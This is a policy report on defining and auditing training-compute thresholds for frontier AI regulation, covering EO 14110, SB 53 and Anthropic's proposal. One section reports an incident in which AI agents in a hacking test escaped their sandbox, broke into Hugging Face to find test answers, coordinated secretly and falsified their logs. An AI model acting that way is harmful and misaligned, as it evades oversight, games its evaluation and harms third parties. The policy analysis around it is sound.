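Executive Order 14110 also contained a threshold for computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large one had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they used it to train a model. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
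- Data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively". Two machines could therefore belong to the same cluster through a chain of fast links, without a direct connection.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order did not name a number format, exclude sparse speeds or explain how to count a combined multiplication and addition. The number of H100s that reached the threshold therefore depended on the reading:

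| Reading of 10^20 operations per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense, multiply-add counted as one operation | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, dense, multiply-add counted as two | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense, multiply-add counted as two | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse, multiply-add counted as two | 25,300 |

An owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was well below the threshold because its training used 16-bit numbers. The government could have replied that "theoretical maximum" means the fastest mode suitable for training, which would be 8-bit.

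The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule of September 2024 would have removed two of these ambiguities by specifying speeds "without sparsity" and counting each multiply-add as two operations. It did not name a number format, so the threshold could have equaled either 101,000 or 50,500 H100s. The Bureau estimated at the time that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

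The proposal also raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so machines in separate buildings could have counted as one cluster. But the text still referred to "data center networking", and an operator could have disputed whether that included a long-distance link between two cities.

An earlier US definition, in the October 2022 export rules, was more precise about number formats. According to KPMG, it defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Both speeds give the same product when multiplied by their bit length, so the definition implicitly weighted operations by bit length. The cluster threshold corresponds to 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits but 800 million at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure is almost the same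 as the 790 million TPP that the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each country in its middle group.

### From a cluster's speed to a training total

Rearranged, the European Commission's hardware-based formula gives the time a cluster needs to reach a given training total:

time = training total ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

For a run of 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation:

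10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The executive order's cluster threshold therefore roughly matches its model threshold, since a cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in about a month. A smaller cluster could also train one but would take longer. For example, 25,000 H100s would take about 117 days at 16-bit precision.

The table shows how long 101,000 H100s would need for 10^26 FLOP:

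| Utilisation | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 days | 29 days |
| 40% | 29 days | 14 days |
| 60% | 19 days | 10 days |

Switching to 8 bits rarely halves the time, because some of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits or more and the network between the chips does not become faster. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30% after the switch, the run would take about 19 days.

The utilisation and the peak speed must refer to the same number format. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second has a utilisation of about 40% against its 16-bit peak and 20% against its 8-bit peak. Combining the 40% with the 8-bit peak would double the calculated total. This error is easy to make because, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) points out, a manufacturer's headline speed typically assumes the lowest precision the chip supports.

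Leaving out utilisation causes a larger error. The Frontier Model Forum describes a quick estimate that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed. At 40% utilisation, this overstates the total by a factor of 2.5. The estimate works as a first check, because a developer whose result is below the threshold can be confident that the true total is too.

### Several sites, rented chips and mixed hardware

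#### Training across several sites

Suppose a developer has 40,000 H100s in each of three cities. At 8 bits, each site has a peak of about 8 × 10^19 operations per second, so no site would have met the executive order's definition by itself. Together they have 2.4 × 10^20. The 2024 proposal would have covered them as one cluster if the links between them were faster than 300 Gbit/s and counted as data-centre networking.

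Slower links do not prevent joint training if the sites exchange results only occasionally. For a model with 300 billion parameters, a complete set of 16-bit updates is 600 gigabytes, which takes 48 seconds to send over a 100 Gbit/s link. If the sites did this every half hour, the transfers would take less than 3% of the time, although infrequent exchanges can make training less effective. A definition that relies on network speed could therefore miss a group of sites that trains a single model.

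A threshold for the training total avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the developer has to add up the operations from all sites. But the sum is difficult to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based rules.

#### Rented capacity

The order's duty to report clusters applied to whoever possessed the hardware, which for rented chips would normally be the cloud company. A developer could rent 35,000 H100s from each of three companies and control more than 10^20 FLOP/s without possessing a cluster. A cloud company could have to report a data centre in which thousands of customers each used a few chips and nobody trained a large model.

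The order provided for a separate rule requiring US cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these were runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster meeting the definition above. A foreign developer that split a run of 2 × 10^26 operations between two data centres too small to meet that definition would therefore have exceeded the model threshold but fallen outside the criteria.

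Billing records can show how many chip-hours a customer bought, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider sees only the chip-hours it sold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. If a customer bought a third of those hours from each of three providers, each provider would see a total well below the threshold. The paper cites a proposal for providers to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The providers or a government would have to combine these records to catch a split run.

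#### Different chips in one cluster

To find the peak speed of a mixed cluster, one multiplies the number of chips of each type by their speed and adds the results, using the same format for all of them. Suppose a Chinese developer has 30,000 Nvidia H200s, 20,000 AMD MI325Xs and 25,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Huawei chip performs roughly 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many with 8-bit integers, but has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The table gives the speeds in units of 10^19 operations per second:

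| Chips | 16-bit | Fastest floating-point mode, 8-bit or longer | Fastest mode including 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H200 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 MI325X | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 25,000 Ascend 910C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 13.2 | 15.2 |

The cluster is below 10^20 at 16 bits and above it in the other two columns. A rule that counted integer operations would double the Huawei chips' rating, even if the developer never used integer operations for training.

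The sum can also overstate what the chips achieve together. If the developer gave every chip the same amount of work, the faster ones would wait for the Huawei chips, and the cluster's effective 16-bit peak would fall by about a fifth. Giving the faster chips more work would recover some of the loss, but combining chips from three manufacturers requires a lot of extra programming.

The European Commission's weighted average for mixed hardware can give a wrong total if the chip types differ in utilisation. For example, calculating each type separately gives about 1.17 × 10^19 operations per second for 10,000 B200s at 30% utilisation and 10,000 H200s at 50%, all working at 16 bits. Using the average speed and a simple average utilisation of 40% gives 1.30 × 10^19, which is 11% too high. The separate calculation needs no extra information.

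### Three possible common units

Two governments could compare their models and data centres using operations at a declared number format, bit-weighted operations or H100-equivalent hours. To see how these differ, suppose a developer trains the same model twice on H100s, once with 16-bit numbers and once with 8-bit. Each run takes 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation.

| Unit | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
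|---|---|---|
| Operations, with the format declared | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Bit-weighted operations | 1.6 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 |
| H100-equivalent hours | 70 million | 35 million |

#### Operations at a declared format

Under this approach, developers count each operation once and state the format they used. The model's total therefore stays the same when the developer switches to a shorter number format, which makes sense if its capabilities also stay the same. For chips and clusters, the rule names one format, such as dense 16-bit, and rates every chip by its speed in that format.

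The 2006 US export formula for whole computers is a precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security based it on the speed of 64-bit calculations, partly to remove the "inflation" that calculations with shorter numbers had introduced into the old rating.

However, the chosen format can become outdated. The H100 performs only 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a 64-bit rating is a poor measure of its value for AI. A 16-bit rating would not reflect the B300's unusually fast 4-bit mode. A manufacturer could also remove the declared format from a chip, and officials would then have to decide how to rate a chip that only emulates it.

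#### Bit-weighted operations

The export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already use bit-weighted operations to add up different kinds of chips. They require licence applicants to calculate the TPP of every chip in a shipment and report the total. Bit-weighted operations need no reference chip and work for both integers and floating-point numbers.

The unit is weaker as a measure of training, because moving from 16 to 8 bits would halve a model's total without necessarily making the model less capable. A developer near a threshold could therefore get below it by changing format. Calculating an exact total would also require knowing how many operations the run performed in each format. As a measure of hardware, the unit gives an operation twice the weight when the bit length doubles, but the circuit area for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the bit length. This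 helps explain why some chips gain more performance than expected from shorter numbers.

#### H100-equivalent hours

Chip-hours are the easiest starting point because companies already record which chips they use and for how long. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip type and hours for each job, convert everything into a single unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. The logs are meant to show how much of a company's hardware goes into developing more capable models, compared with serving customers and other work. Hours are more useful than operations for this purpose because they also cover idle chips.

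The result depends heavily on the conversion ratios. One B300 is worth:

- 2.5 H100s if both chips work at 8 bits.
- 3.8 H100s by TPP.
- 7.6 H100s if each chip uses its fastest floating-point format, which is 4-bit for the B300 and 8-bit for the H100.

A data centre with 40,000 B300s could therefore count as 101,000, 152,000 or 303,000 H100-equivalents. "H100" also needs a definition, because the version on a standard expansion card has about three quarters of the 16-bit speed of the version used in large clusters.

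No single ratio fits every kind of work, since an H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 H100s for training but about 1.2 for serving a few users at a time. Counting in H100s also leaves out how well a developer uses its chips. Two companies could each report 70 million H100-hours of 16-bit training, but at 30% and 50% utilisation their totals would be about 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, on opposite sides of the 10^26 threshold.

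## Whether one number can mark the dangerous models

The case for a single training threshold shared by several states assumes that more training compute makes models more capable, that more capable models are more dangerous, that few developers can afford to cross the threshold, and that it stays informative for years after lawmakers choose it. Where these assumptions fail, a threshold misses dangerous models or covers many harmless ones.

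### More training compute, more capability

Scaling laws support this claim best when one developer trains successive models by similar methods. If the developer uses ten times as much compute and changes little else, loss falls by a fairly predictable amount. A regulator has to compare models from different developers, and those comparisons are less reliable because each developer has its own data, architecture and training methods.

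In a post on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who ranked models by compute would therefore have placed Grok-3 above newer and much stronger models.

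McCandlish's post doesn't include a method for counting compute. Even after the clarification about reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether the totals include generating synthetic data. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN on the forum, thinks the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The post shows that a threshold of 10^26 misses some frontier models, though perhaps not the best ones.

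The compute a model uses to produce its answers weakens the link further. A model can reason longer before it answers, or attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise success, 100 independent attempts give it a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100), without further training. Breaking into a computer system is often such a task, because the attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

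*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it uses more compute at inference.

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that a developer pays for extra inference every time someone uses the model, but pays for training only once. Repeated attempts also help much less when it is expensive to check which one succeeded, as with 100 different plans for a laboratory experiment. And a company that can afford a lot of inference can usually afford a large training run, so a training threshold may still cover it.

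### More capability, more risk

Capability matters for many serious harms. For example, a model that can't write working attack software is unlikely to break into a well-defended network. But risk also depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it and what subject it knows about. The former US executive order accounted for subject by setting its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

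*Beyond Training* reports that the AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk can fall as compute rises. For example, a developer that uses more compute to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests raises the training total but probably makes the model safer.

In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

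Defenders of thresholds usually argue that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, described compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The report said regulators should also consider early risk evaluations and a model's effects after release. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its comments on the draft report that most things governments regulate vary continuously, and that governments set numerical limits anyway.

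How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on what the law does to the models it covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If such a law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to write some unnecessary documents. The same mistake under a ban would stop useful research.

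### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The attack came from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, during an OpenAI test of how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service linking their isolated test environment to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to their test.

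Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them were using to communicate secretly, and that 700 joined the attack. No one could have told from the underlying models' training compute that the filters were missing or how many copies were running at once.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. McCandlish blames the compute threshold. According to IT之家, he argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the rules. The law's definition of a reportable incident is a better-supported explanation. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

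- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
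- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three don't fit an intrusion in which nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is arguable. The agents falsified parts of their activity logs, according to the independent investigation that Mission Local cites. KQED considers the incident exempt because it began in a safety evaluation. However, the exemption covers deception only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. Even without the exemption, someone would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

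The state gave no detailed reasons. Its emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cyberattack, which suggests that the state based its decision on the type of incident. The compute threshold could also have been an obstacle, since all four situations concern frontier models and OpenAI has not published training totals for the models involved. McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' figures. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that the earlier bill would have covered the incident. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, so his view seems to assume that at least one of OpenAI's models had crossed it.

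A lower compute threshold alone would therefore probably not have made the intrusion reportable. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the month before Hugging Face's disclosure, proposed a threshold of 10^25 but kept most of California's incident definition. Under that proposal, too, a loss of control would be reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury, or if the deception clause applied.

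After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state published recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If the legislature adopted those standards, less would depend on whether a model had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

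### How many models a threshold covers

The opposite complaint is that the 10^26 threshold will soon cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it when President Biden's order introduced it in 2023. The think tank cites a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number would grow by almost 90% a year, in a category lawmakers intended for a handful of systems.

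The forecast is hard to check. Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 publicly disclosed models covered those at 10^25 and above, so it isn't comparable. A current count for 10^26 would depend heavily on outside estimates, because developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Claude, as McCandlish says, a count based on their estimates would include Claude models that are actually below the threshold. The threshold would therefore miss those models, even though they are capable.

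The number of models is also a poor guide to the number of regulated companies, since 200 models could come from 20 developers releasing ten each. In California, each of the larger developers would need one safety framework, although every new frontier model would need its own transparency report. The price of a training run limits how many developers can take part. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented chips, but that price falls as chips improve, so more companies will be able to afford it.

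A threshold that covers 200 models doesn't necessarily cover too many. If each model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, a government would have reason to regulate all of them. A model doesn't become safer because a competitor has released a better one. Showing that a threshold covers too many models would require evidence about what the additional models can do.

### How long a threshold stays informative

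Developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means training an equally capable model with less compute, for instance through better architectures, cleaner data or more effective training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

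Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough update. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. By December 2026, Claude models trained with at most 10^26 FLOP outperformed it by a wide margin. The compute needed to match Grok-3 had therefore fallen by a factor of at least 4.6 in under 22 months, halving at least once every ten months. This comparison relies on an outside estimate for Grok-3, and xAI may have trained it less efficiently than was possible at the time. But the true pace could also be faster, because the Claude models did much more than match Grok-3.

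Progress also seems to have accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. McCandlish also expects AI-driven research to speed up progress, even if training runs don't grow much.

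The table shows how much compute a capability would need if it first took 10^26 FLOP:

| Time since the first such model | Compute needed if it halves every 8 months | Compute needed if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

A developer could reproduce the capability with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months at the slower pace, or a little over 13 months at the faster one. The four-month column is only an illustration, because METR measured overall capability, which also improves when a company uses more compute.

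These gains make it harder to control AI by monitoring large data centres, which worries backslashN. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, at the slower pace in the table, the same chips could reproduce the capability in about 36 days. backslashN mentions a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish algorithmic advances because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Publishing becomes risky once smaller, unmonitored clusters can exploit the advances too.

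One reply is that leading developers use the same improvements and still build the largest models they can, so a high compute total still identifies the leading models. This is a reasonable defence of a threshold meant to find those models, and it implies that governments should raise the threshold as training runs grow. To find every model with a particular dangerous ability, they should instead lower it as algorithms improve. Much of the disagreement over the right number comes from using one definition for both purposes.

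### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

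McCandlish's company supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 operations. He now describes that threshold as a starting point and argues that it misses capable models, and his company's releases are good evidence for this.

EconoTimes reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. Sacks has a point if that threshold is used on its own, because a training run of that size costs about $7 million in rented chips at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many start-ups can afford.

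The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's full proposal. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt however much compute it used. A company that spent more than $1 billion a year on research would be covered even before it sold anything, but it could easily pay for safety tests and reports. Sacks' comparison of 10^25 FLOP with leading models at around 10^27 also makes the proposed threshold look further below some companies' frontier models than it is. A frontier Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have used eight times the threshold.

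Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden smaller competitors, so its support for a lower threshold deserves some suspicion. McCandlish replies that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26. He can't verify this without the rivals' figures, but the exemption for smaller companies makes a commercial motive less plausible.

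The $500 million revenue threshold has no stronger scientific basis than the compute threshold. It was part of a political compromise about which developers to burden. The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists a higher revenue threshold among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to base the definition on capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would develop the definition with industry and update it regularly. The think tank argues that under a compute threshold, two equally capable models can face different rules because one developer trained more efficiently or distilled its model from a larger one. This unequal treatment is the most serious defect of a compute threshold, and choosing a different number wouldn't fix it.

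But a capability definition is hard to apply, because officials can test a model only once it exists and need some way to decide which of thousands of models to test. They also have to choose between a fixed and a relative standard. Under a fixed standard, such as the ability to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, the number of covered models grows as the ability spreads. Under a relative standard, such as matching the most advanced models, the number stays small, but dangerous models are no longer covered once better ones appear. The think tank wants a definition that tracks relevant risks and covers relatively few models, but those aims will conflict if dangerous abilities become common.

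### Combining compute with other tests

A law can use compute to find candidates and a second test to decide which of them have duties. The table applies three rules to invented cases:

| Developer and model | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
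| Large company with $10 billion in AI revenue, efficient frontier model, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without a product, $2 billion in research spending, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small company with a specialised biological model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Military laboratory with a secret budget, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

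Anthropic's combination works well for the first three cases. None of the three rules covers the biological model, which would need a separate threshold or a capability test. The military laboratory case shows why a rule that works within one country may fail between two countries.

#### Compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities for different states to measure in the same way. An operation is the same in China and the United States, and the total doesn't depend on prices or on who owns the laboratory. The two governments would still need to use the same rules for counting operations, especially those used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

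#### Revenue and research spending

Financial tests help spare small companies, but governments would struggle to apply them in the same way. A state laboratory may have no revenue. A conglomerate that uses AI in advertising, shopping and cloud services has to decide how much of its income is "AI-derived", and a different accounting method could move it across the $500 million threshold. California avoids this question by counting gross revenue, but that figure includes income unrelated to AI.

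Research spending has similar problems. A billion dollars pays for more engineers in a country with lower wages, and a government can supply chips or electricity below cost. Each state could keep its own rules for exempting developers from paperwork and audits based on their finances. But an exemption based on revenue makes little sense for a shared limit on dangerous models, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

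#### Capability

Two governments giving the same model the same test would also have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the compute it may use for each answer. In the earlier example, the model succeeded 5% of the time with one attempt and 99.4% of the time with 100. The governments would also have to prevent developers from training on the questions or making a model deliberately underperform.

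Tests of programming or mathematics are the easiest to share. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks measure the risk more directly, but their questions can reveal dangerous knowledge or what a government considers its weak points. Rival states could more easily agree on the categories of test than exchange the questions.

Pre-training loss is another possible common measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set themselves common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has an advantage over total training compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so a limit on loss wouldn't account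 for the skills that models gain at that stage. Governments would also have to measure loss on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others.

#### Inference compute

A limit on inference would cover what training thresholds miss, but it would probably be the hardest kind of limit for jurisdictions to share. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how models run after training. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual requests would also expose far more about users than counting the operations in a training run.

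The most practical approach for rival states is to share a training compute threshold that triggers notification, then run agreed capability tests on the models above it. If the only immediate duty is to notify, 10^25 FLOP is a better threshold than 10^26, because missing an efficient frontier model would be worse than some extra paperwork. A ban at 10^25 would be hard to justify without a capability test, because it would also stop many developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

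## What makes a compute definition auditable

A compute definition that is easy to apply can still be hard to check. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described training compute as relatively simple and cheap to calculate, which is true for the developer because it knows its model's size, its data and its chips. A regulator or a rival government starts with none of this information.

An auditable definition is one whose result a second party can check from evidence, within a stated margin of error. Four tests help to decide whether a definition qualifies:

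- The quantity leaves records, preferably ones that someone keeps for another purpose, such as billing.
- A second party can recompute the figure from those records.
- Both sides know how far the result may lie from the true value.
- The check does not require the model's secrets, such as its weights, design or training data.

The last test matters most between governments. A national regulator can order a company to open its files and punish it for lying, but a foreign government can't. A developer also has good reason to worry about what information a foreign inspector might take away.

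### Counting operations from the model's design

The architecture-based formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, is the easiest to recompute because an auditor needs only the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), both of which training software records. The error is modest for a conventional model, about 6% for Llama 3.1-405B.

Confidentiality makes auditing difficult, because an auditor has to see the model's configuration and training logs to verify the developer's figure. The auditor could read these files at the developer's premises and take away only the total, which reveals little about the model. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and so does training one with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. But a foreign government that saw only the total would have to trust the auditor.

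Logs can also be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a possible remedy called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of these copies and checks that the results match. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating 1% would take about 700,000 H100-hours at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or roughly $1.3 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

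A verifier needs the weights and the data to repeat segments of a training run, so one proposal is to repeat them on a neutral cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. These protocols are still immature. They can show that the recorded training took place, but not that the developer recorded all of its training.

### Counting operations from the hardware

Three of the four inputs to the hardware-based formula are easy to obtain and reveal little about the model. Allocation logs or cloud invoices show the number of chips and their running time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed for each number format.

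Utilisation is hard to audit because developers usually calculate it from the operations their model needs per token and the tokens it processes per second. This requires the same confidential information as the architecture-based method. Without it, an auditor can only estimate total compute within a wide range. For example, 70 million recorded H100-hours at 16-bit precision and a typical utilisation of 20% to 60% give a total between 5.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run might have used 8-bit numbers, the upper end rises to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

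Because a chip's peak speed limits how much compute it can perform, the same records can still show that a smaller developer stayed below the threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit training, or 14 million in 8-bit training. The auditor can check this without learning anything about the model, but can't use the method to prove that a larger developer crossed the threshold.

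The H100 already contains counters that track operations, memory accesses and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them suitable for domestic rules when operators cooperate, but weak against an adversary.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Chip-hours avoid the utilisation problem. Scheduling software and cloud bills already record them, and a second party can add them up without knowing anything about the model.

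An auditor can also check the chip-hours in a company's log against the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available every two weeks. If its log accounts for only 31 million, either the chips were idle for the other 2.6 million or the log is incomplete, and the auditor can ask which.

Dean and Larsen build their November 2026 proposal on this kind of accounting:

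1. The company logs every job with its chip type, time window and chip-hours. For research jobs, it also logs the owner, the code and datasets, and any further jobs they started. For jobs that serve customers, it logs the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts the hours into one unit and classifies the jobs by whether they help to develop more capable models. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company estimates idle time separately.
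3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The company would also describe about 30 of the projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This is a fairly strong check. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). At 5%, the chance would be 79%. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

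Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong incentives to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with those incentives. Any such figure depends on auditors being able to find all of a company's compute and tell capabilities work from other work. The 6% figure is a projection for a proposed scheme, and Dean and Larsen write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

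An audit with an error of 6% would show roughly how a company divides its compute, but it could be too inaccurate for enforcing a training threshold. If the error applies to all of a company's compute, an audit of a company with a million H100s could be wrong about 60,000 of them. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 49 days.

The scheme only partly passes the confidentiality test. Adding up hours reveals little about a model, but an auditor checking whether a job improved capabilities has to look at the job's code and data.

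### Counting installed chips

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors have to establish that the compute they can see follows the declared allocation, and that the company is not hiding other compute. Ruling out hidden compute requires a count of installed chips.

At a declared site, inspectors can compare the racks with purchase records and serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

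Undeclared sites are much harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined intelligence service could presumably locate more. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

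Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month at 16-bit precision, but would need more than nine months for 10^26. Satellite monitoring is therefore a much better safeguard for the 10^26 threshold than for the 10^25 threshold.

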